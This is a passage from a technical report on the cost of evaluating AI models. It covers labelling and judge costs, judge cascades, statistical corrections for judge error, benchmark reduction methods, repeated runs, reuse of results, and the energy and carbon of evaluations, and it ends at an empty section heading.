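A person took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one rubric. At that pace, the 2,700 ratings behind the agreement check took 27 to 54 hours, not counting the meetings. Labelling everything by hand would have taken 3,300 to 6,600 hours with a single rater per item. At PaperBench's $100 an hour, that is $330,000 to $660,000, at least 26 times the illustrative $12,600 for GPT-6 Astra. The human raters also made mistakes that Zhou and colleagues attributed partly to tiredness. People who label harmful items also have to read them.

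### Ways to save, and where they fail

The simplest way to save money is a batch discount, which some providers offer to evaluators who submit many requests at once and wait hours for the results. A 50% discount would take $660 off PaperBench's grading bill with o3-mini. Batching suits labelling and grading well because one call rarely depends on another. It doesn't help an agent in the middle of a rollout, or an evaluator who needs grades within minutes to find a fault in the set-up.

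Caching saves money when many calls begin with the same text. ADeLe's labelling prompts start with the rubric and end with the item, so one cached rubric can be reused for thousands of items. With the invented lengths above and OpenAI's 90% discount for cached text, the input for one label would cost 75% less. The whole labelling bill would fall by only about a third, from $12,600 to $8,100, because the discount doesn't apply to the reasoning the annotator writes. In PaperBench, calls for the same submission share the text of the paper, but the selection of code files can change with the criterion, and caching only covers the text before the first difference.

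An evaluator can also ask for several marks in one call. Starace and colleagues merged the finer branches of a PaperBench rubric so that the judge gave one mark to each group of criteria. This cut the cost of grading tenfold, and for one submission the score stayed close to the original. They call the result preliminary and report that the method did badly in other cases because the judge has to weigh many requirements at once.

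Merging calls saves more when they share more input. PaperBench's criteria share a long paper and a body of code, which a merged call includes only once. ADeLe's labels share only a short item, so putting all 18 rubrics into one call would reduce the input by about 16% at the lengths assumed here, and the annotator would have to apply 18 scales without confusing them.

Switching to a small judge can save almost all of the grading cost, but some small judges are too inaccurate to use. In PaperBench, o3-mini was accurate enough and GPT-4o-mini was not. The evaluator needs a set of human-graded answers to check a judge's accuracy. Some judges also refuse to grade harmful material, and the evaluator still pays for those calls.

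### Cheap judges that pass on the hard cases

In a cascade, a cheap judge grades everything and passes the cases it is unsure about to a more expensive one. The average cost per answer is

cost = c_cheap + e × c_strong

where c_cheap and c_strong are the two judges' prices per answer and e is the share passed on. The saving disappears if e is large, and the result suffers if the cheap judge is confident when it is wrong.

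*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, on seven test datasets, a cascade that matched the best LLM judge in its comparison group cost between 5.6% and 46.8% as much as that judge. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot answers, a cascade beat the best judge in its group by 3.7 points, but that judge was weak there. The cascade scored 1.4 points below the best single judge of any kind when the researchers picked the confidence threshold with hindsight, and 3.0 points below when they picked it on separate data, as a real evaluator would have to.

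According to the paper's subtitle, the cheap judges are "Wrong in the Same Places" as the expensive ones, and a cascade can't correct an error that both judges make. Paying for more judges doesn't reliably help either. On four of seven data sets with graded scales, the median of three LLM judges was less accurate than the best single judge, though the difference was statistically clear on only one.

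*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests how well a cheap judge's confidence predicts its errors. The judge, JEV, returns a verdict and a probability for each possible verdict, without an explanation. It was correct on 99.8% of the items that 13 other LLM judges all got right, so it can safely settle easy cases. When one of its errors was compared with one of its correct verdicts, both chosen at random, the error had the lower confidence 76% of the time in one setting, where guessing would give 50%. On prose with no reference answer, every LLM judge tested was close to chance and still confident, so a cascade that passes on only low-confidence verdicts for further review would accept most of these.

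A third design lets every judge abstain. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the evaluator sets a target for how often verdicts should agree with human ones, and three models judge each case in order of increasing size until one is confident enough to decide. With a target of 81% agreement on a set of summaries, the largest model handled fewer than 30% of the cases. With a target of 70%, the three models together decided 93% of the cases, and the smallest settled more than half. As the target rises, more cases go to the larger models and more end without a verdict. The evaluator then has to pay humans to grade these cases or report a score for only the easier ones.

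A cascade also has to beat the best single judge at a similar price. If GPT-4o-mini graded PaperBench first and passed 30% of the criteria to o1, the cost would be 8 + 0.3 × 830 = $257 per paper. That is almost four times the cost of using o3-mini alone, which nearly matches o1.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct the score without regrading every answer. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

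The judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes. Its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The observed pass rate combines rightly passed and wrongly passed answers:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

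Suppose a judge passes 40% of a model's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The true share of correct answers is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 35%. Out of 1,000 answers, 353 are correct. The judge passes 335 of those and 65 of the 647 wrong ones, for a total of 400.

The same judge would understate a high score, giving 86.5% to a model that is right 90% of the time. Most of that model's answers are right, so the judge would wrongly fail more of them than it would wrongly pass. Raw scores therefore make models look more alike than they are. With a very good judge, the correction is small. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.98, an observed 40% would be corrected to 39.6%.

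The two rates are estimated from a sample of human-graded answers, so the sample's size limits the precision of the result. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives an interval of about 5 points either side of the 35%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the human-graded sample, so having the judge grade thousands more answers would barely narrow the interval.

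### Why one correction does not fit every model

A judge can be better at spotting one model's mistakes than another's, perhaps because one model explains its wrong answers more convincingly. Suppose two models are both right 35% of the time, and the judge's specificity is 0.90 for the first and 0.80 for the second. The judge passes 40% of the first model's answers and about 46.5% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the first model's error rates, they become 35% and 43%, so the gap grows from about 6.5 points to about 8 even though the models are equally accurate.

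Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. He compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually better by 4.8 points. One of the judges, Mistral Large, was poor at grading Qwen's answers and close to useless on Gemma's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Its raw grades put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that lead to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

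Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from a 64-point lead for Qwen to a 53-point lead for Gemma. When the judge is this inaccurate, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies small errors in the sample.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same grader for every model and to validate it against human judgements on a representative sample. Fiedler's result is a reason to draw a separate sample from each model, because a grader's error rate can differ between models.

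Prediction-powered inference uses such a sample in another way. It starts from the share of answers that humans passed in the sample and adjusts it with the judge's grades:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose humans pass 35% of 200 answers drawn at random from one model, and the judge passes 41% of the same 200 but only 40% of all the model's answers. The sample seems to contain slightly too many good answers, so the estimate moves down from 35% by the one-point difference times the weight λ, which depends on the judge's quality. For a judge with the error rates of the earlier example, λ is about 0.8, which gives an estimate of 34.2%. For a useless judge, λ is zero and the estimate stays at 35%.

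With that judge, 200 human grades give about the same precision as 600 would without it. In Fiedler's biology test, a refined version called PPI++ was the only method that put Gemma ahead. It estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, but the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside its interval.

Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the human-graded sample differs from the rest of the test, for example by containing easier questions. The older formula tolerates that difference if the judge's error rates stay the same. Evaluators who can draw a random sample of each model's answers for human grading have good reason to choose prediction-powered inference, because they then don't have to assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

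Checking a sample of 200 grades for each of 15 models is practical when answers are short. It would take 30 to 60 hours if each check took as long as assigning an ADeLe label. But in PaperBench, an expert needs about 12 hours to grade one submission, which costs three times as much as the attempt.

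## How much can an evaluation be reduced before its results change?

Every cost described so far grows with the number of items, so the most direct way to save money is to use fewer. Benchmark reduction means estimating a benchmark's scores or rankings from a fraction of its items. How many items an evaluator can drop depends on what they need to know. A sample may rank ten models correctly even if it gives each of them the wrong score. Even a sample that gives the right scores may miss the rare failures that matter most in a safety test.

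### Why many items are redundant

An item helps to rank models only if some of them pass it and others fail. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), at least 95% of the entries in the ranking passed 28 of the tasks, so those tasks are almost useless for telling which agent is better. Items can also duplicate one another. If the same models pass and fail two questions, the second adds no information about the models' ranking, even if one question is about law and the other about chemistry.

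HELM contained a lot of such repetition. In 2023, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computing it required by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order, according to Hugging Face. HELM is a static benchmark, meaning the model answers each item once and takes no actions.

### Random samples

The simplest reduction is to draw items at random and report the share that the model gets right. The expected error follows from the usual formula for sampling without replacement:

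standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / k × (1 − k/N))

Here p is the model's score on the full benchmark, N is the number of items in it, and k is the number kept. About two-thirds of random samples give a score within one standard error of the full score. For a model that scores 70% on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the score on 100 random questions has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

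The number of items needed for a given precision depends little on the size of the full benchmark. With a benchmark of 200 items, an evaluator would still need 67 of them for the same precision of 4.6 points. MMLU can therefore be reduced 140-fold, but the smaller benchmark only threefold. Agent benchmarks are usually small, which is one reason they can be reduced less.

Ranking models takes fewer items than estimating their scores, as long as every model answers the same items. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 65%, and only A is right on 10% of the items and only B on 5%. If each model answers its own random sample of 100 items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 6.6 points. If both answer the same sample, the standard error is 3.8 points, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and so affects the gap less.

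*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tries to explain why random sampling often compresses a benchmark well but remains unstable. The instability matters because an evaluator draws only one sample, which may be an unlucky one. Most of the methods below try to choose items more carefully.

### Choosing representative items

Anchor Points, which Vivek and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the results of earlier models to select test items. It requires answers from at least ten such models to every item. The method groups items that have similar patterns of passes and fails across these models, then tests new models only on the most central item of each group, called the anchor point.

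Each anchor point has a weight proportional to the size of its group. If three groups contain 500, 300 and 200 items, and a new model passes the first and third anchor points but fails the second, its estimated score is 70%. In practice, estimating a score well takes more than three groups, but ranking models does not take many more. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, between 1 and 30 items were enough to rank 87 combinations of model and prompt.

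The method assumes that items which earlier models found alike will also be alike for the next model.

### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory (IRT) for human exams. It describes each item by how hard it is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The chance that a model answers an item correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty and α is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. For an item with β = 0 and α = 1, a model with ability −1 succeeds 27% of the time and one with ability 1 succeeds 73% of the time. If α is 3, the two figures are 5% and 95%, so a single answer says much more about which model is stronger.

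ADeLe's ability curves have the same S shape, but GPT-4o assigned the difficulty levels from written rubrics. In IRT, a program finds the values of θ, α and β that best fit a large table of past results.

tinyBenchmarks, published by Polo and colleagues in 2024, applies this to language models. It gives each model several abilities instead of one, groups items with similar parameters and keeps a central item from each group. A new model answers only these. The program estimates the model's abilities from the answers, predicts its chance of success on all the items it never saw, and combines the predictions with the observed answers. This cut MMLU from 14,000 items to 100 with an error of about 2%. A similar reduction took the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, from 29,000 items to 180.

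These early results all come from models that answered without long reasoning. They show that static benchmarks of that period contained many redundant items, but they are weaker evidence about today's models.

### Spending more only where it matters

An evaluator can test models in rounds instead of giving them all the same small test. Flash-HELM, from Perlitz and colleagues' work on HELM, starts with a short, coarse test of every model and saves detailed tests for the top candidates. For example, testing 30 models in full on a benchmark of 10,000 items takes 300,000 answers. If all 30 answer 100 items, the best 10 continue to 1,000 and the best 3 complete the benchmark, the total is 39,000 answers, or 13%. The top models get exact scores and the weakest get rough ones, which suits a buyer but not someone who wants to study weak models.

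Adaptive testing picks each item based on the model's previous answers, as some computerised school exams do. In item response theory (IRT), the information that one answer gives about a model's ability is α² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer and α is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a given α, this is greatest when p is one half, so a model that keeps answering correctly gets harder items. Hofmann and colleagues developed such a method for language models in 2025. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) lists others, including TailoredBench, which builds a separate subset of items for each model.

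Adaptive testing has drawbacks. Two models may answer different items, so comparing them depends on the fitted item difficulties being accurate. Evaluators also have to wait for each answer before choosing the next item, so they can't send the whole test as one discounted batch.

### Choosing items by their demands

Methods based on past results need results from many models. tinyBenchmarks used complete results from 319 models, and a 2025 successor, metabench, used more than 5,000. A new or private benchmark has no past results, so *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used demand labels like ADeLe's instead.

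GPT-4o rated each item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands. A program then grouped items with similar ratings and kept one from each group. The researchers estimated a new model's score in two ways. The first was a weighted average of its results on the kept items, as in Anchor Points. For the second, they fitted a curve of success against difficulty for each demand and used the curves to predict its results on the remaining items. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever looked more reliable.

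They tested this on the 28,659 items of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 95 models whose results the past-results methods had not used. The table gives the average distance from the true score, in percentage points. "IRT clusters" is a weighted average over groups of items with similar IRT parameters, and "gp-IRT" adds predictions for the items that were not run, as tinyBenchmarks does. Scales++ Lite replaces GPT-4o's ratings with those of a small neural network, which rates all the items in under 20 minutes.

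| Items kept | Random | IRT clusters | gp-IRT | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (0.25%) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 143 (0.5%) | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 287 (1%) | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 573 (2%) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Scales++ is a full point better than random sampling at 72 items, but the two are level at 573. In the random column, four times as many items halve the error, as the formula predicts.

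Bean and colleagues count every LLM call as equally expensive. On that basis, the labels for Scales++ take 16 × 28,659 = 458,544 calls, about an eighteenth of the number needed to run 300 earlier models on every item. A larger random sample is a more useful comparison. A sample of 143 random items gives a smaller error than 72 items chosen by Scales++, and it needs only 71 more calls per model. The labels would therefore save calls overall only after roughly 6,500 models had been evaluated. Most evaluators should draw more random items, unless the labels already exist or each answer costs far more than a label.

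Scales++ had a lower error than random sampling on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions with no public table of past results. With 1% of the items, its error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random sampling. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2 points. The test included only six models.

### Where careful selection loses to chance

An evaluator usually has results for old models and wants to test a new, stronger one. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reproduces this situation by training item-selection methods on results from the weakest 50% or 70% of models. The methods then estimated the scores of the strongest 30% from a tenth of the items. Random sampling produced smaller errors and more accurate rankings than nearly all of them. Only AIPW, a relative of prediction-powered inference, did about as well as random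 sampling.

Suppose all earlier models failed the same 300 items. The items' pass-fail patterns are identical, so Anchor Points puts them in one group and keeps a single item to represent all 300. If a new model can solve half of them, the estimate will count either all 300 as solved or none. Random sampling doesn't assume that items with the same past results will have the same result for a new model.

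When the new models resembled the old ones, the ranking reversed, and random sampling and AIPW did significantly worse than the selection methods. A developer who tests successive checkpoints of one model can therefore benefit from using a selected subset. A random sample is safer for a frontier model that may be unlike earlier models.

### Why agents are harder

Hugging Face reports reductions of 100-fold to 200-fold for static benchmarks, but only 2-fold to 3.5-fold for agent benchmarks. The agent range is its summary of *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). Ndzomga's own figures are slightly lower, with 44% to 70% of the tasks removed, a 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold reduction.

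His rule is to keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The rule is based on item response theory (IRT), in which the information in an answer is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve the task. This product is 0.25 when half the agents solve the task, 0.21 when 30% or 70% do, and 0.05 when only 5% do.

Ndzomga tested the rule on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks, and on seven of HAL's benchmarks. He always chose the tasks without using the agent under test. In some tests he also left out every agent with the same scaffold, or every agent that joined the leaderboard later. He compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when they agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. With SciCode excluded, the correlation averaged 0.94 for the rule and about 0.88 for random samples of the same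 size.

The benchmarks differ more than the averages suggest. On Terminal-Bench, the filter and random sampling both reached 0.98. On Online Mind2Web, the filter reached 0.92, while random samples averaged 0.81 and one fell to 0.54. SciCode has only four tasks in the band, too few for the filter to work.

The filtered tasks preserve the order of agents much better than their scores. When Ndzomga used small subsets to predict full scores, the best selection method for each benchmark explained 90% of the variation under the easiest conditions, but only 65% when the scaffold was new. He therefore advises evaluators to publish rankings from the reduced set, not raw scores. He also says that five to ten agents must first complete the full benchmark. After a big jump in ability, evaluators need to run the full benchmark again, because tasks that used to be difficult become easy and no longer fall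 within the useful range of difficulty.

The rule also distorts cost estimates. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) found in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that an attempt at a hard task on SWE-bench Verified Mini cost an average of $4.38, compared with $2.59 for a task in the middle band. Skipping the hard tasks therefore reduces the cost by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of tasks, but extrapolating from the cheaper tasks will underestimate the cost of a full run by about 20%.

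### Newer results for agents

Studies from the autumn of 2026 report larger reductions than Ndzomga's, though they apply different tests.

| Study | Tasks or runs kept | Reduction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 50 of 295 tasks (OSWorld) | 5.9× | Rank correlation of at least 0.95 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 52 of 63 tasks (OSWorld 2.0) | 1.2× | Rank correlation of at least 0.95 |
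| Asgari and colleagues | 100 of 500 tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 5× | Score within 0.8 points for one agent |
| Ayyad and colleagues | 10% of tasks (software repair) | 10× | Median score error below 5% |
| *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates* | 17% of runs | 5.9× | 97.5% of pairs in the same order |

In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. For each agent, they used the other agents' results to choose a subset of tasks, then estimated that agent's score from the subset. They took the smallest subset size at which the estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full results, provided that subsets one task larger and one task smaller also met the threshold, in case a single size did well by luck. This rule shrank OSWorld almost sixfold but OSWorld 2.0 hardly at all, so a reduction that works on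 one benchmark may fail on its successor.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways of choosing tasks without using past results. Category Partition, an old software-testing technique, estimated scores best. It groups tasks by visible features, such as their software project and the length of their description, and takes one from each group in turn. With a fifth of the tasks, it had the lowest median error on five of ten benchmarks. For one agent, it cut the cost of SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47 and missed the full score by 0.8 points. That single case is weak evidence, since a random sample of 100 tasks would come as close about one time in six.

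The same experiments show that a test reduced for one purpose can be wrong for another. Failures appeared in 53% of the tasks that an LLM annotator picked as hardest, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks. Picking tasks this way helps a developer find faults, but the results can't be used to estimate the score. Similarly, *MemRiskBench* (2026) concludes from its results that a subset that ranks agents correctly is not enough for detecting the high-risk ones.

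In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected a subset of tasks for developers who retest one agent after every change. The researchers grouped tasks by whether the agent had solved them before, compared the step-by-step records of those attempts, and kept the most typical tasks in each group. A 10% subset cut token use from 3.44 billion to 345 million. Its average error was only 3 to 11% smaller than that of the best random method, which draws in proportion from the same groups. The main benefit was avoiding bad draws, since the random method's error could reach 35%. The median error of just under 5% is still too large to detect a two-point improvement in the agent.

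Evaluators can also shorten rollouts instead of dropping tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes stopping a rollout partway and predicting its outcome from the steps so far.

These studies suggest that some agent evaluations can be reduced more than 3.5-fold. None of the studies comes near a 100-fold reduction, which would leave only five of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks.

### When the full benchmark is too small already

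Reproducing a ranking with fewer tasks is useful only if the ranking is reliable. Suppose that two agents attempt the same n tasks, and one succeeds on m tasks that the other fails, while the reverse never happens. If the agents were equally good, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)^m. This first falls below 5% when m is 6, so the smallest difference in success rate that this test can detect is 6/n. That is 12.5 percentage points for the 48 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini that Srinivasan and Menzies analysed, and it would be 25 points for half as many tasks.

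Agents on seven benchmarks were ordered so that each one cost more and scored higher than the last. In 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to the next, the data were not enough to confirm that the more expensive agent was better. Some of the ranking that a reduced benchmark preserves is therefore probably due to chance.

Srinivasan and Menzies suggest looking for a good agent within a budget instead of ranking all the agents. They used successive halving, which works like Flash-HELM. All the candidates attempt some tasks, the worse half drops out, and the rest attempt more. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, spending $354 instead of $5,400 was enough 80% of the time to pick an agent that the full data could not distinguish from the best affordable one. This 15-fold saving depends on the evaluator knowing in advance what each attempt will cost, which is rarely the case. The method was also less reliable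 at finding the single best agent, which it did only about 60% of the time even with a quarter of the full budget.

### Repeats or more tasks?

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. An evaluator with money to spare can repeat the same tasks or add new ones, and the better choice depends on which kind of accuracy they want to measure. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

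For generalized accuracy, the error has two sources. Tasks differ in how likely the agent is to solve them, and the outcome of each attempt is partly luck:

squared standard error = (between-item variance + within-item variance / repeats) / items

An agent that solves half of its tasks 89% of the time and the other half 11% of the time has a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.10. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the between-item term disappears when the agent attempts every task, because the estimate doesn't have to generalize to other tasks. The errors below are in percentage points.

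| Design | Rollouts | Error, generalized accuracy | Error, accuracy on the original 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 tasks, 8 times each | 800 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 800 tasks, once each | 800 | 1.8 | – |
| 50 of the 100 tasks, 16 times each | 800 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Running each task eight times costs as much as running eight times as many tasks, but it reduces the error in generalized accuracy far less. Even endless repeats would not bring that error below 3.9 points. Eight repeats do, however, cut the error in the score on these particular 100 tasks by almost two thirds. In the last row, the evaluator drops half of the tasks to pay for repeats, and both errors are much larger than with all 100 tasks and eight repeats.

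New tasks take work to create. Writing one PaperBench rubric took weeks, so repeated runs on existing tasks may be the only extra data an evaluator can collect.

The balance between the two variances differs from test to test. NIST fitted a statistical model that, like IRT, estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. The language models it tested scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one on small tables and one on logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. The table set would therefore benefit more from extra questions, and the fallacy set from repeats.

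### Repeats as a measure of reliability

Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails consistently, which adding new tasks cannot show. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents with the same average can fail in different ways. If an agent fails on the same tasks every time, its users can learn to avoid them, which they can't do when failures are unpredictable. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times to tell such agents apart, and want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

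Hugging Face reports that an agent's success rate on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when a task counts only if the agent solves it eight times in a row. The second figure would be less than 2% (0.6^8) if the agent had a 60% chance of solving every task on each attempt, and 60% if it always solved the same 60% of tasks. The actual result lies in between, so the agent solves some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

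Hugging Face estimates that running HAL eight times instead of once would raise its cost from $40,000 to $320,000. A filter that halves the number of tasks would reduce that to about $160,000, still four times the cost of running the full set once.

### Reusing results

Reusing existing results costs less than running an evaluation again. Hugging Face argues that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often test the same models on the same benchmarks because published results rarely contain enough detail to build on. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, tries to fix this with a common format for evaluation results, a public collection of them, and programs that convert the logs of popular testing software.

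Reusing a result once would halve its cost per user, saving about as much as Ndzomga's filter without dropping any tasks. Hugging Face says that reuse would save more than all the reduction methods combined, but it gives no calculation. The reduction methods also depend on shared results. Ndzomga could do his study only because HAL and Terminal-Bench publish the outcome of every task for every agent. He asks other benchmarks to do the same in a single table, with the model, scaffold and date on each line.

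Reuse is valid only if the old run matches the one that the new evaluator would have carried out. The record therefore has to identify the exact version of the model, the benchmark and subset, and the scoring rule. It also needs the prompt, the reasoning setting, the limit on output length, and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the answers. For agents, the scaffold and the budget matter as much as the model. Where a judge marked the answers, a later user needs to know which one, because judges differ. A single average isn't enough to separate the two kinds of variance either, so the record should list the outcome of every attempt. (For harmful items, publishing that much carries risks of its own.)

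Reported costs should also be checked. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated HAL's costs from its token logs and found that one run listed at $1,789.67 should have been listed at about $180. The listed figure seems to include cached tokens twice.

Few published results meet this standard. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined about 102,000 results from public sources, including Every Eval Ever, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so outsiders can rarely check a score against another party's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

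## How much energy and carbon does an evaluation use?

A provider's bill doesn't list the electricity behind the tokens, so an evaluator has to work it out in two steps:

electricity = tokens × energy per token × data-centre overhead

emissions = electricity × carbon intensity of the grid

Researchers usually give energy per token in joules. A device that draws one watt uses one joule a second, and 3.6 million joules make one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills. The overhead is the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is all the electricity the site draws divided by the part that reaches its computers. Cooling uses much of the rest. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas that power generation emits per kWh, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

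PUE and the carbon intensity of electricity both depend on where the computers are. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2026), whose figures seem to date from 2022, gives a PUE of 1.5 for the data centre used to train most of Noor, a family of Arabic language models, and an average of 1.11 for Google. It gives a carbon intensity of 27 grams per kWh for Google's Montreal site. The German grid emits about 328 grams per kWh, so the same run would cause about twelve times the emissions there.

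The German figure comes from *Tug of Watts* (Sudhi, Billi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 small models on medical exam questions with a single GPU. A model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) used the most energy, 0.089 kWh. Multiplying that by 328 grams per kWh gives 29 grams, but the paper reports 34 grams, which would correspond to a PUE of about 1.16.

"Energy per token" normally means total energy divided by the number of output tokens. This total includes the energy used to read the prompt, so the figure holds only for tests with a similar ratio of input to output. It would give a near-zero estimate for a judge that reads 5,000 tokens and writes one digit. Using separate rates for input and output, as the cost formula does, fixes this. *Towards Green AI* (2026) measured these rates by sampling a GPU's power every tenth of a second and matching the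 readings to the time of each token. It counted the energy used before the first output token appeared as the energy for reading the prompt.

The formula leaves out the water that data centres and power stations use for cooling, the manufacture of the hardware, and the power that idle machines draw. Lakim and colleagues skipped manufacturing because manufacturers publish so few figures. A server that an evaluator reserves for a day and uses for an hour still draws power for the other 23. The commands and software tests that agents run also need computing, but *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026), for example, counts only the language model's share.

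### Measuring it on one's own machines

Nvidia's GPUs and Intel's processors report their own power draw. CodeCarbon, a free program, reads these figures every few seconds, estimates the memory's share from the amount installed, and adds up the energy used over the run. On the machine that Sudhi and colleagues used, it estimated the processors' power too, from their rated maximum and how busy they were. Users can set CodeCarbon to count the whole machine or only the program under test, and *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) counted only the program.

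*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared CodeCarbon's energy estimates with readings from a cheap plug-in meter for 30 image classifiers and 20 language models run on one workstation. CodeCarbon's estimates were consistently 20–30% too low. The cruder method of multiplying the GPU's rated power by the running time gave estimates up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones.

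*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared chip readings with whole-server sensors on a larger machine, and its results suggest where the missing energy goes. While an agent repaired software, the two GPUs drew 56% of the power, the processors 24% and the memory 1%. The remaining 19%, which is close to Fischer's shortfall, went to fans, power conversion and other parts that CodeCarbon can't measure. Measuring only the GPUs misses between 41% and 45% of this server's energy use. These shares depend on the machine, so a correction factor from one server is only a rough guide for another.

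### Estimating it for closed models

Evaluators reach a closed model through an API, the interface a provider offers to other people's software, and have no access to the hardware behind it. Predictions of energy use work well when the hardware is known. *TokenJoule* (2026) describes a calculation that came within 9.5%, on average, of other researchers' measurements. But for a closed model, the evaluator has to guess the hardware, the model's size and the number of customers who share each GPU.

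Response time can help estimate the energy used by a model behind an API. If a busy GPU draws roughly constant power, energy is power multiplied by time. In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) tried this with two Mistral models available both for download and through an API. They timed 100 prompts on six kinds of Nvidia GPU and then through the API. For the larger model, the API's time per token was close to that of recent GPUs, so they applied the energy per token they had measured on one of those GPUs. For the smaller model, this approach gave about 100 watt-hours for the API's answers, while a calculation from rated power gave 62 watt-hours.

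The researchers conclude that time is a reasonable proxy, but nobody measured the electricity Mistral used, so the method's error is unknown. The number of customers sharing a GPU is a particular problem, because if twenty requests run side by side, each is responsible for about a twentieth of the power but may take almost as long as it would alone.

In *SEALing the Gap*, Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026) trained a program on published measurements to predict a prompt's energy use from its token counts, response time, model size, quality scores and an assumed GPU. In cross-validation, which tests predictions on results held back from training, the average error was 5–7% for models within the range of sizes the program had learned from. For larger models, which include many of the best ones, it was 25–32%. On two outside measurements, the predictions were 22% and 17% too high. All of these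 tests used open models with known hardware, and a wrong guess about a closed model would add to the error.

Company disclosures would answer much of this question, but Krupp and colleagues describe providers' disclosure policies as often opaque. A company's average energy use per prompt would not be enough, since a benchmark item can use far more energy than an average question. *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents* (2025) asks developers to publish at least the energy per token and the number of tokens their agents use on an established benchmark.

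### What researchers have measured

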